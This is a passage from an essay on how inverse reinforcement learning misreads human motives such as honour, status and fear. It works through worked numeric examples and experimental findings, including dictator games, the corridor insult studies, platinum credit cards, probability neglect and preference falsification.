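The learner from the £10 example, which values an outcome at own money + w × the other's money, can't explain these choices with any value of w. A dictator who first splits the $10 equally must have a w of at least 1, but if the same dictator then prefers $9 to that split, w can't be more than 0.8. The two who had planned to keep all $10 and then left with $9 gave up a dollar even though the receiver gets nothing either way. The learner can only treat such choices as mistakes and lower its estimate of how reliably people pick what they want.

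Adapting Battigalli and Dufwenberg's taxi example, Dana and colleagues suggest this utility instead:

U = X − m − a × |e − m|

Here X is the sum, m is the gift, e is what the dictator thinks the receiver expects, and a is the dictator's sensitivity to that expectation. Let X be $10, e be $5 and a be 0.5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and giving $5 is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a receiver who has never heard of the game expects nothing. This dictator keeps everything in an ordinary dictator game and so looks selfish, but will pay $1 to leave the game and avoid that impression.

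The dictators might instead have left because they wanted to escape responsibility, were glad to have no decision left to make, or thought the experimenters wanted them to leave. A second study therefore added a private game, in which the receiver would get any gift as part of an ordinary payment for an earlier task and would never learn where it came from. All three explanations apply to this game as well, but only 1 of 24 dictators left it, compared with 9 of 21 who left the original game.

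The groups were small, but that difference is hard to attribute to chance. The effect on the gifts is less certain. Dictators gave an average of $1.79 in the private game and $2.67 in the original one, but chance could explain that gap. Still, 13 of the 24 private dictators gave something, so formulas like the one above also need a term for real generosity.

Similar behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 field experiment in which the psychologist Samuel Gaertner had a caller telephone white liberals and conservatives in the United States. The caller, whose voice suggested that he was African American, said he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime and asked them to ring a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. Gaertner concluded that liberals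 were more concerned not to appear racist by refusing.

A learner given only the calls that reached the request would infer that liberals cared more about the stranded driver. If it also had the early hang-ups, it would have to reconcile that inference with liberals' apparent wish not to find out whether he needed anything. Hanging up on a wrong number is ambiguous, though, because some people may just have been busy.

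These experiments don't fully isolate honour. A dictator who leaves the game unseen avoids the receiver's bad opinion but also avoids disappointing the receiver, and Dana and colleagues discuss both. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox studied people whom a partner had trusted with money. More of them betrayed the partner when the betrayal was obscured than when it was revealed, although the payoffs were identical. Li and Cox attribute this to concern for how much a betrayal hurts the person who learns of it. This motive depends on what the partner believes, but it is closer to kindness than to vanity. A learner whose state representation includes the partner's beliefs would still have to find out why the person cares about them.

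### What an insult changes

The experiments on sharing are about looking generous, whereas honour in the strict sense concerns an affront. Cohen and colleagues staged an affront in three experiments, with 83, 173 and 148 participants. The participants were white male students at the University of Michigan, some from the North of the United States and some from the South. As they walked down a corridor, an assistant bumped into some of them and called them "asshole".

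In the third experiment, a second assistant, 6 feet 3 inches tall, then walked straight at the participant down a corridor too narrow for both. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was 2.74 metres away on average, while those who had been insulted kept going until he was 0.94 metres away. The insult made much less difference to northerners, who stepped aside at 1.91 metres without it and 1.49 metres after it.

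The participants also met another man, who in one condition had seen the insult. They could win $100 for guessing most accurately what he thought of them. On a scale of masculine qualities from 1 to 5, southerners guessed that he would rate them 3.05 if he had seen the insult and 3.48 otherwise. Their ratings of themselves did not change, so the result fits honour, which concerns what others believe, better than self-respect.

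Other results fit less well. Cohen and colleagues expected a public insult to provoke more aggression than a private one, but it did not. They blame their set-up, in which the witnesses were strangers the participant would never see again. But we would also expect this result if southerners were defending their self-respect or following a rule about insults. The researchers say that southerners may find the insult more offensive or may have different rules for answering one, and that they can't separate these two explanations with their data.

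The first two experiments produced weaker evidence. When asked to finish a story about a man who makes a pass at another man's fiancée, 75% of insulted southerners wrote a violent ending, compared with 20% of southerners who had not been insulted. The insult did not have this effect on northerners. In the second experiment, which used different and more ambiguous stories, the insult made no difference to how anyone responded to them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and by 33% to 42% in everyone else. Insulted southerners were no more willing than the rest to accept electric shocks to prove their toughness.

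*Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), a critical review on Replication Index, a website about replication, judged that only the corridor result had clear statistical support. It reported no known replication of the experiments and said that even clear results need repeating when researchers have measured so many things.

The Dutch train study by IJzerman and colleagues comes closest to a follow-up. On a local train between Amsterdam and Rotterdam, an assistant bumped into 21 men and told them to watch it, and left another 21 alone. All 42 then filled in a questionnaire about honour, with statements such as "My honor is my reputation". Among the bumped men, observers rated the anger of those with strong honour norms at about 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.5 for those with weak norms. The men with strong norms also looked less fearful and less resigned.

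The study measured norms directly, so it doesn't use a man's region as a stand-in for his values. But it recorded how people looked rather than what they chose to do, and its sample of 21 insulted men is small, so the corridor result still lacks a direct replication.

If the corridor result is real, a learner that tracked only the two men's positions would wrongly infer that some southerners like to hold the middle of a corridor, or don't mind a collision. Recording the insult as a feature would improve its predictions in that corridor. But the learner might then predict that an insulted man would also refuse to step aside for an empty trolley, even though a trolley can't form an opinion of him.

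### Refusing an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers £2 out of £10 and the responder refuses.

Honour can explain the refusal. The responder may feel that taking £2 marks them as somebody who can be pushed around, and may give up the £2 to avoid that. Fairness can also explain it, if the responder dislikes an £8/£2 division more than they like having £2. So can spite, since refusing costs the responder £2 and the proposer £8.

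The learner from the £10 example models only the last of these. Accepting is worth 2 + 8w and refusing is worth 0. If responders refuse 80% of the time, w must be about −0.42, so they would give up 42p to make a stranger lose £1. The learner would then predict that, two times out of three, the same people would pay £1 to destroy £4 of the other player's money after an equal split of £10.

An experimenter could separate the motives by changing the game. The table gives the expected behaviour of a responder with one strong motive. It includes self-respect and retaliation (the wish to punish someone for being unkind) because both are easy to mistake for honour. Hiding the answer means that only the responder ever knows whether they refused, as with the hidden gifts in Dana and colleagues' private game.

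| Motive for refusing £2 | A computer picks the division | Nobody learns the answer | The proposer keeps £8 regardless | The responder can pay to harm the other after an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Does not pay |
| Self-respect | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Does not pay |
| Retaliation | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Does not pay |
| Dislike of unequal outcomes | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Does not pay |
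| Spite | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Pays |

Dana and colleagues cite experiments that bear on the first column, by Sally Blount in 1995 and by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher in 2003. Responders minded unequal outcomes less when a computer had generated them, or when the person dividing the money had no equal division to choose. Spite and a dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain this by themselves, because the money is the same whoever or whatever divides it. Honour, self-respect and retaliation all can, since each is a reaction to what another person has chosen to do. Hiding the responder's answer would distinguish honour from the other two.

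## Status as a preference about rank

A responder who refuses £2 out of £10 may dislike inequality, or may hate ranking below the proposer. Someone who cared only about status, meaning their rank among other people, would rather have £2 while everybody else has £1 than £10 while everybody else has £20.

Rank is scarce, unlike honour. Everyone in a village can have a reputation for honesty, but only one person can be the richest, and whoever moves up a place moves someone else down. Economists call a good *positional* when its value to the owner depends on what other people have. Status and honour overlap when someone wants others to believe that he ranks high, which is one reason people wear expensive watches.

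Envy is pain at someone else having more. An envious man is content once he and his neighbour have equally good cars, whereas a man who wants status needs the better one. *Inequity aversion* is a dislike of unequal outcomes in both directions, so an inequity-averse man is also uncomfortable when his own car is better.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, put inequity aversion into a formula. For two people it is

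U = own money − α × (how far the other is ahead) − b × (how far the other is behind)

where each bracket is zero if it doesn't apply. In a larger group, each bracket becomes an average over all the other people. Fehr and Schmidt write b as β, which here already stands for reliability in the Boltzmann rule. They assume that b is at least 0 but less than 1, and that α is at least as large as b, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. At b = 0.5, a person who is ahead doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or hand it over. At α = 4, a person who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other lose $1.25.

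A person who enjoys being ahead has a negative b. Fehr and Schmidt write that such people "clearly exist", but leave them out of their model because these people make almost no difference to the outcome of the games in the paper. A learner can therefore infer very little from those games about who wants status. For example, a responder offered £2 out of £10 gets 2 − 6α by accepting and 0 by refusing, so the responder refuses if α is above one third, whatever the value of b.

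The dictator game has the same weakness. Keeping all £10 is worth 9 to a dictator with b = 0.1 and 13 to one with b = −0.3. An equal split is worth 5 to both, so both do best by keeping the money, although the first is slightly uneasy about having more and the second enjoys it.

A private choice that costs the chooser nothing would separate the motives better:

| Motive | £10 each, or £10 for you and £4 for the other | £10 each, or £10 for you and £16 for the other |
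|---|---|---|
| Money only | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Envy | Indifferent | £10 each |
| Inequity aversion | £10 each | £10 each |
| Status | £10 for you and £4 for the other | £10 each |

### Second from last

*Last-Place Aversion* (Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which concern for rank and aversion to inequity would lead to opposite choices. A computer randomly assigned each player a different sum, spaced a dollar apart, and showed everyone the resulting ranking. Each player then received another $2 and had to give it to the person ranked just above or just below them.

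Suppose six players hold $1, $2 and so on up to $6, and the player with $2 must give a separate $2 to the player just above or just below. The giver falls into last place if they give it to the player below, who then has $3, but stays second from last if they give it to the player above.

Players nearly always gave the money to the person below them, except those second from last, who gave it to the person above between a quarter and a half of the time. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain this exception with any values of α and b, because in this group it favours giving to the person below by the same amount, (α + b) ÷ 5, for every player who has a neighbour on each side. The learner from the £10 example values a dollar equally whichever stranger gets it, so it would infer that a player who gave upwards half the time was indifferent.

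Kuziemko and colleagues add a separate term for rank, which in its simplest form is a fixed bonus for everyone who isn't last. With α = 0.5 and b = 0.25, a bonus of more than 15 cents makes the player with $2 prefer giving to the player above.

In another experiment, 84 players chose between a sure payment and a lottery with the same average value. Winning the lottery could move them up the ranking. Players in last place chose the lottery significantly more often than players at other ranks, who all chose it at about the same rate. A learner that left out rank would infer that the poorest players like risk. It might then recommend risky investments to them even when a win would not change their rank.

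Being watched probably doesn't explain much of this, because the players sat behind blinders, chose their own screen names and received their money privately. Kuziemko and colleagues concede that a game may make people care more than usual about finishing last. The result also depends on the experiment's design. *Last word not yet spoken* (Martinangeli and Windsteiger, 2020) found no aversion to last place when it repeated the earlier study. It did find the aversion when ranks stayed fixed from round to round, along with a more general dislike of changes that reverse people's ranks.

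### A card that loses value as it spreads

Status causes a further problem when a machine uses inferred rewards to decide what to give to many people. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 own a certain card. To its owner, the card is worth 2 in itself plus 8 times the share of the group without one. Since 90% of the group have no card, the card is worth 2 + 7.2 = 9.2 to each owner.

A learner with no feature for other people's cards attributes the whole 9.2 to the card itself, so it predicts that giving cards to the other 90 people will produce a gain of 90 × 9.2 = 828. But once everybody has a card, each is worth only 2. The 90 new owners gain 2 each (180 in total) and the 10 old owners lose 7.2 each (72 in total), so the true gain is 108.

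The learner's prediction for any one person is nearly right. If only one more person receives a card, 89% of the group still have none, and the card is worth 9.12 to its new owner. The error comes from adding up 90 predictions that each assume nobody else will receive a card, and from ignoring the old owners' losses. With n owners, the total value of the cards is

n × (2 + 8 × (100 − n) ÷ 100) = 10n − 0.08n²

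which is highest at 62 or 63 owners. From the 64th card onwards, every gift lowers the total, while the learner still counts each one as a gain of 9.2.

The example ignores the discomfort of going without a card. If each person without one also lost 0.8 from being outranked, the 90 people's discomfort would exactly cancel the prestige of the 10 cardholders. Giving everyone a card would then produce a gain of 180, though whether envy should count at all is a moral question.

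### Platinum cards in Indonesia

Purchase records can't easily show whether real goods work this way, since a person who buys a Ferrari may just like Ferraris. Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, therefore worked with an Indonesian bank whose platinum credit card normally required an income of about $35,500 a year. The bank telephoned 835 gold-card customers and offered each of them all the platinum benefits for about $26 a year. Some were offered the benefits on a new card that looked like their old one, and others on a real platinum card.

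The platinum card was accepted by 21.0% of customers offered it, compared with 13.7% for the plain card. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. A learner that recorded only the fee, credit limit and benefits would have to predict the same rate for both offers, about 17%.

Some customers may have doubted that the plain card carried the same benefits, but only 1% of those who declined it and answered a follow-up survey said so. Others may have preferred the look of the platinum card, which the callers described as elegant. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can't rule that out.

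The next experiment kept the design the same and changed what customers knew about other people. The bank asked 93 platinum customers whether they would pay a slightly higher fee for a new diamond card with identical benefits. Callers told 42 of them that the bank had lowered the income requirement for the platinum card, which meant that many people who earned less than they did would now get one. Of these 42 customers, 17 wanted the diamond card (40.5%), compared with 11 of the other 51 (21.6%).

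This is close to the card example, because the platinum card's benefits stayed the same while its prestige fell. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment, since chance would produce such a gap about one time in 15. The callers also told the 42 customers that people on lower incomes could not apply for the diamond card. The call may therefore have made the diamond card more attractive as well as making the platinum card less so.

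Bursztyn and colleagues also examined the card records of 2,492 customers. Gold customers with the highest credit limit made 11% of their transactions in restaurants, bars and other places where companions might see the card. For platinum customers with the lowest limit, the share was 18%. Among customers with the same type of card, the share did not differ significantly by credit limit.

A learner with only these records would infer that platinum customers like eating out more. But when the researchers surveyed 362 customers, they found no significant difference in the number of restaurant meals. Platinum customers were apparently more likely to pay with the platinum card, although 48% of them had another card that offered cash back. The bank did not assign the cards at random, so people who care about status may have been more likely to get a platinum one.

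This suggests that people want others to think they rank high, since a person who only wanted to know their own rank would have no reason to show the card in restaurants. This wish may vary with self-esteem. In an online experiment with 405 participants, some wrote about something that had made them proud and others summarised a film. Those who wrote about pride were then willing to pay less for a gift card for luxury clothes, relative to one for ordinary clothes. A learner that observed someone only when their self-esteem was low could overestimate how much they usually care about status.

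### Choosing between two worlds

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds, according to Harvard Magazine. In the first, they would have twice as much as other people. In the second, they would have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. When the question was about income, 48% preferred the first world, where they would earn less but rank above others.

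The 48% may include people who dislike inequality rather than seek status. Suppose the choice is between £50,000 while others earn £25,000, and £100,000 while others earn £200,000. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the poorer world is worth 45,000 and the richer one 20,000. An inequity-averse person would therefore choose the poorer world despite disliking their own advantage there. Adding a world in which everybody earns £50,000 would help distinguish the two motives, because an inequity-averse person would prefer it to both of the others and a status-seeker would not.

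The respondents also gave up no money by choosing the poorer world, and people at one school of public health may not be typical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers to such surveys depend on the survey's design and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real rather than relative income. The essay *People Barely Care About Relative Income* points out that anyone who wants to feel rich could move to a poorer neighbourhood, but almost nobody moves for that reason.

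Migration is good evidence against the idea that rank matters more than anything else. It is weaker evidence against a modest taste for rank, because moving also changes a person's job prospects, schools and distance from family. People who move may keep comparing themselves with their old friends. Fehr and Schmidt cite Truman Bewley's report that workers in non-unionised firms compare themselves only with their own firm and the people in it. If so, a move across town would not change their rank.

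### Reputation in a shared orchard

People can also compare themselves by how much they contribute. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play a video game called *Clean Up* in groups of five (*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, 2025). Players earned money by collecting apples, which grew more slowly as a river filled with pollution. Anyone could clean the river, but cleaning took time away from collecting apples.

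Each group played seven rounds in which every player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each person had recently cleaned. In another seven rounds, the other players all looked alike and people could see only their own record. Groups cleaned significantly more when players were identifiable, and they earned more as a result.

Hughes and colleagues then trained simulated players with this reward:

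reward = apples − α × (how far own cleaning is below the group average) − b × (how far it is above)

This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with cleaning in place of money. The researchers set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and b between 0.16 and 0.20, so a simulated player was penalised about 15 times as heavily for cleaning less than average as for cleaning more. Like the human groups, the simulated ones cleaned more when players were identifiable, and took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories.

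Hughes and colleagues' formula penalises simulated players for having a worse reputation than their peers but does not reward them for having a better one, although the paper describes the players as wanting a better one. Five players who all clean the same amount avoid the penalty, so everyone can be satisfied at once, as with honour.

The study also doesn't show that people have this motive. The researchers built it into the simulated players instead of inferring it from human behaviour, and they accept that other models might fit. The human players could pay to fine one another, and distinct colours made it easier to remember who had been idle. Some people may therefore have cleaned the river to avoid a fine.

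### Recording what other people have

A defender of inverse reinforcement learning can reply that the reward function in the card example is only missing a feature. If it includes the share of people without a card, it correctly values a card at 9.2 when 10 people own one and at 2 when everybody does. Comparing the total reward before and after the gifts, including the old owners' rewards, then gives the true gain of 108. Some methods infer a weight on other people's welfare, but this cannot replace the missing feature because it does not represent how one person's card reduces the value of another's.

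The learner can estimate the weight on the new feature only if the number of owners varies. If 10 people in 100 always own the card, the data fit a card worth 9.2 in itself just as well as one worth 2 with 7.2 of prestige. Suppose the learner observes that the card is worth 6 to an owner when half the group have one. The value has fallen by 3.2 and the share without a card has fallen by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5. The weight on that share is therefore 3.2 ÷ 0.4 = 8, and the card itself is worth 2.

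This works only if nothing else that affects the card's value changes at the same time. As more people buy a good, advertising may increase, or buyers may learn from their friends that it is useful. Either could make the good more attractive while its prestige falls, so the learner would underestimate the taste for status.

The data must also record what people believe about others' holdings. The Indonesian bank had lowered its income requirement months before it offered the diamond card, so platinum cards were equally easy to get for both groups of customers. The groups differed in what the callers had told them, and a record of how many people held the card would not have shown this difference.

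Finally, the learner needs information about whom each person compares themselves with. If an owner compares herself only with her colleagues and all of them have the card, the card is worth 2 to her, even if 90% of the city don't have one.

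## Fear as a cost, a belief and a way of deciding

Honour and status are things people want, so a learner with the right features can represent them in a reward function. Fear is harder to represent this way. Being in danger is unpleasant, and people give things up to avoid it, so fear can be a cost. Fear can also change what a person believes, by making a harm seem more likely than it is. And it can change how they decide, by making them freeze or run without weighing their options.

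Suppose a person often visits a friend across a river. Taking the bridge instead of a detour saves time worth 10. Each crossing carries a 0.1% chance of an accident, and the learner assigns an accident a harm of 1,000 on the same scale. The expected harm is 1 per crossing, so crossing is worth 9 more than the detour. At β = 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the person will almost always cross. But they cross on only 12% of visits, which is the rate the rule would predict if crossing were worth 2 less than the detour.

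The person may mind the harm more than the learner assumed. If they value it at 12,000 and put its chance at 0.1%, crossing is worth 10 − 12 = −2. Or they may value the harm at 1,000 but believe its chance is 1.2%, which also gives −2. Anyone who weighs the options and prefers the detour must value the harm at more than 10,000 if they put its chance at 0.1%, or put its chance above 1% if they value it at 1,000. But the person may not be weighing the options. They may know the danger exactly and want to cross, then turn back at the sight of the drop.

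A standard learner assumes that people know the true chances and weigh them, so it attributes the whole effect to the harm and infers a value of 12,000. A machine that used this value to look after the person's home would spend up to 120 to remove a 1% chance of the same injury there. If the person is simply mistaken about the risk on the bridge, removing the risk at home is worth 10 to them.

Each explanation also calls for different help:

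| Why the person avoids the bridge | Engineers halve the danger, and the person knows it | The person learns the true chance | The person must commit the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is worth 12,000 to them | Usually crosses | Usually detours | Usually detours |
| They think the chance is 1.2% | Usually crosses | Usually crosses | Usually detours |
| They turn back at the sight of the drop | Usually detours | Usually detours | Usually crosses |

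Someone who dreads the injury needs a safer bridge, and someone who overestimates the danger needs accurate information. Someone who panics at the drop may do better by agreeing in advance to let a friend drive them across.

### Risk aversion without fear

People can avoid risks without being afraid. In expected-utility theory, which *Rediscovering Risk* describes as the dominant model of risk in public policy and economics, a gamble is worth the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Each extra pound usually adds less utility than the last. If someone's utility is the square root of the money, a coin toss for £100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while a certain £36 has a utility of 6. They take the £36, although the gamble pays £50 on average. They have no mistaken belief and need not feel anything about the coin.

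This kind of risk aversion can't explain the detour, because the 10 and the 1,000 already measure value rather than money. Another possible explanation is *loss aversion*, the idea that utility is steeper for losses than for gains. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) traces it to a 1979 proposal by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the danger counts as 2 instead of 1, and the person should still cross. The detour would be the better choice only if losses weighed more than ten times as much as gains. Mellers and Yin treat sensitivity to losses and pessimism about risk as separate influences on people's choices, much like the cost and the belief in the bridge example.

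People may also know a probability but give it the wrong weight. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, as Mueller-Trede et al. (2018) explain, people react strongly to changes in probability near impossibility and certainty, and weakly to changes in between. A simple formula with this property is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where p is the true probability and w(p) is its weight in the decision. At γ = 1 the two are equal. At γ = 0.5, a chance of 0.1% gets a weight of 3.1%, so the danger on the bridge costs 31 and the person takes the detour. Telling them that the chance is 0.1% won't help, because they already know. A learner that tried to infer beliefs from the detour would wrongly conclude that they thought the chance was 3.1%.

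### When the odds stop mattering

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) challenged theories in which people simply combine how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. It emphasised what people feel at the moment of choice, which may not follow the odds. In a 1975 experiment cited in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%.

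The amount people will pay to avoid a shock can be nearly as insensitive to its probability. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes a study that asked participants how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that might give them a painful but harmless shock. People facing a 1% chance offered a median of $7, and people facing a 99% chance offered a median of $10. Probability made far more difference when the possible harm was a $20 penalty instead.

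A learner that assumed people weigh the odds correctly would infer from the $7 that a shock is as bad as losing $700, and from the $10 that it is as bad as losing about $10, so no single cost fits both. An inflated belief is also unlikely to explain the prices, because the researchers stated the odds, though some participants may not have believed them. The weighting formula fits only if γ is about 0.08, which gives a 1% chance a weight of 41% and a 99% chance a weight of 59%. A person with those weights is barely using the probability. However, different people named the two prices, and someone who saw both odds might have named prices further apart.

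Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report a similar pattern. People wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a shock as a 100% chance. They would also pay the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water when that risk was ten times higher. In a separate paper, Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that people who neglect probability will also respond too little when a high risk falls, because they feel sure the harm will happen anyway. An engineer who judged a safety measure by whether frightened people started using the bridge might wrongly conclude that the measure had failed.

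The evidence for a general link between strong feelings and insensitivity to odds is less secure. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people react more to a change from impossible to possible or from certain to uncertain, but less to changes in between. In one experiment, 40 participants imagined choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Only 35% chose the kiss when they were certain to get the prize they chose, but 70% did when they had a 1% chance of getting it.

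A replication of *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* with 7,218 participants found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as failed. The replication tested the kiss but not the shock, so it weakens the general theory more than the findings about fear.

### Choosing between side effects

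Pachur and colleagues compared feared outcomes with sums of money the same people considered equivalent. Forty students at the University of Basel first stated how many Swiss francs they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. They then chose from pairs of drugs with different side effects at different odds, and from pairs of lotteries that replaced each side effect with the amount the student had stated.

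Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug causes fever 15% of the time and the other causes insomnia 10% of the time. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so a student who weighs the odds picks the drug that may cause insomnia. A student who follows the *minimax* rule compares only the worst outcomes, however unlikely, and picks the drug that may cause fever.

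Minimax best described 5% of the students when they chose between sums of money and 45% when they chose between side effects. The share best described by expected value fell from 60% to 30%. In a later study with 96 students, the share best described by minimax rose from 20.8% to 76.0%. Students in that study had to open boxes on a screen to see the odds, and they did so an average of 5.5 times per choice for money and 4.0 times for side effects.

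Pachur and colleagues fitted both strategies with the Boltzmann rule, so the two share its account of error and differ only in what people compare. A learner that assumes the student weighed the odds, and sees them pick the drug that may cause fever, infers that they consider insomnia more than 1.5 times as bad as fever. Going by the student's own prices, it is only 1.25 times as bad.

The drugs were imaginary, and the students rated how upset, angry or annoyed each outcome would make them, which is not quite fear. In another study, with 80 students, hotel luxuries also led more people to ignore the odds, so the effect is not specific to danger. Prospect theory is another possible explanation. When Pachur and colleagues compared it with minimax on the combined choices about side effects, neither was clearly better. They note that prospect theory can mimic a rule that ignores probability,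 so a good fit does not establish that people weighed the odds.

### Does fear make people take fewer risks?

Fear may also make people more cautious, even about things they are not afraid of. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales reported in 2013 that students became more averse to risk after watching a scene from a horror film. In 2015, Alain Cohn and colleagues found that finance professionals who had imagined a stock market crash invested less in a risky asset than those who had imagined a boom, and their evidence suggested that fear was the reason.

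Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, tried to reproduce the second result among the general public. In their first experiment, 294 people recruited online imagined a crash or a boom, then decided how much of a notional $200 to invest. The investment had a 50% chance of returning 2.5 times the stake and otherwise lost it. One version showed participants the exact odds, while the other hid them and asked for a guess. Comparing the two helps to separate the effects of fear, because if fear makes people overestimate the chance of losing, this should appear in their guesses but have little effect when they can see the odds.

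The imagined crash made no difference to how much people invested, but it had not frightened them much either. Alempaki and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with tasks meant to provoke stronger fear. Across all four experiments, with 1,939 participants, they found no effect on risk-taking, whether or not the tasks changed people's emotions. Where the task changed people's general mood, those who felt better took more risk. Other researchers had also failed to find the effect in students.

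The original result may have been a fluke or an overestimate, or it may apply only to finance professionals. Participants in the first online experiment received a small flat fee plus a bonus of at most $5 that depended on chance. The results are weak evidence about how people behave in real danger, but they give little reason to build a learner on the assumption that a frightened person will be more cautious about everything.

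### An impulsive system and a deliberate one

The person who wants to cross but turns back at the drop has two conflicting tendencies. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, studied what inverse reinforcement learning infers from such a person. His example involves temptation instead of fear. An impulsive system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while a deliberate system values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. The deliberate system chooses, but overriding the impulse has a cost:

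value of an action = deliberate reward − ψ × (best impulsive reward − impulsive reward of the action)

where ψ measures how hard self-control is. The donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the person eats the donut if ψ is above 2.

Peysakhovich simulated people moving around a grid with both foods, with ψ set at 5. People who started near the donut ate it. Others walked to the kale by a route that avoided the donut, since resisting it up close would have been harder. He then gave a standard learner 50 runs from every starting point, along with the true discount factors. The learner inferred that these people liked donuts, because its model allowed no other explanation for why those nearby ate them. A machine using this result would offer a donut to somebody whose deliberate system would rather have nothing.

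The same formula applies to the bridge. The deliberate system values crossing 9 more than the detour. If the impulse to turn back has a strength of 1 and ψ is 11, crossing is worth 9 − 11 = −2, the same as for someone who values the harm at 12,000. A standard learner would again estimate the harm at 12,000.

Choosing a day ahead changes the result because the impulsive system discounts the future more heavily. With Peysakhovich's discount factors of 0.99 for the deliberate system and 0.6 for the impulsive one, committing to cross tomorrow is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.6 × 11, or about 2.3. At β = 1, the person accepts the lift about 91% of the time, but crosses only 12% of the time when deciding at the bridge.

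Peysakhovich distinguishes an impulsive system that foresees being overruled later from one that does not. Learners that assumed the right two-system model recovered both sets of preferences, but those that assumed the wrong one sometimes did as badly as learners using the standard model. A learner that assumed no foresight drew the wrong conclusion about people who had it. A learner that made the opposite mistake still ranked the foods correctly.

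All of these people were simulated, and Peysakhovich left decisions about risk to future work. He also assumes that the deliberate system holds the person's true preferences. This is easier to accept for a dieter than for someone afraid of a bridge, because sudden fear may be a response to a loose plank that the deliberate system has missed. Real panic may also be more extreme than the formula allows, since someone who freezes isn't weighing whether self-control is worth the effort.

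### Saying what is safe

Someone who fears punishment may judge the danger correctly and weigh it sensibly. The learner still infers the wrong preferences, because the person's public behaviour reflects the punishment as well as their opinion. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for people misrepresenting what they want because of social pressure.

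Suppose a citizen disapproves of the government and values answering honestly at 1.8. They believe that saying "disapprove" carries a 1% chance of a punishment with a utility of −400, which is an expected loss of 4. Saying "approve" is therefore worth 2.2 more to them, and at β = 1 they say "approve" 90% of the time. Without that risk, they would say it only 14% of the time. A learner without a feature for the punishment infers from the citizen's actual answers that they like the government.

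Researchers try to measure such concealment with a *list experiment*. They give half the respondents a list of, say, three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a statement of support for the government. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of people support the government, yet most of them have not revealed their opinion.

In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used both methods in China. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party. The list experiments put support between 50% and 70%, and the researchers considered even this an upper limit, because some people may not trust the anonymity of a list.

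A learner trained on direct answers that were 90% favourable would score approval 2.2 points (ln 9) above disapproval. The list experiments imply a gap between 0 and 0.85. The learner would also predict 90% support in a secret ballot. More direct answers would only make it more confident, because fear affects all of them in the same way. Annotators who fear having their work rejected may likewise give the answer they think is safe.

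List experiments can make support look lower than it is, because people sometimes undercount when a list gets longer. They also don't always reveal much concealment. In Russia in early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues used lists to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the direct answers. And because a list experiment estimates only the share of a group that holds a view, a learner inferring what one citizen thinks still has only that citizen's public answer.

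### Arming against a neighbour

A government that builds up its army may be afraid of its neighbour or may want its neighbour's land. Suppose arming costs 5 a year. A fearful government expects its weapons to prevent losses worth 6.39 on average, and a greedy one expects them to bring gains worth the same amount. Arming has a net value of 1.39 to both, so each does it 80% of the time, and a learner that sees only military budgets can't tell them apart.

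The difference appears when the neighbour changes its own forces. Suppose that disarming removes the threat to the fearful government, and that doubling its forces doubles that threat and halves what the greedy government can expect to gain:

| | Neighbour changes nothing | Neighbour disarms | Neighbour doubles its forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful government arms | 80% of the time | 0.7% | More than 99.9% |
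| Greedy government arms | 80% of the time | 80% or more | 14% |

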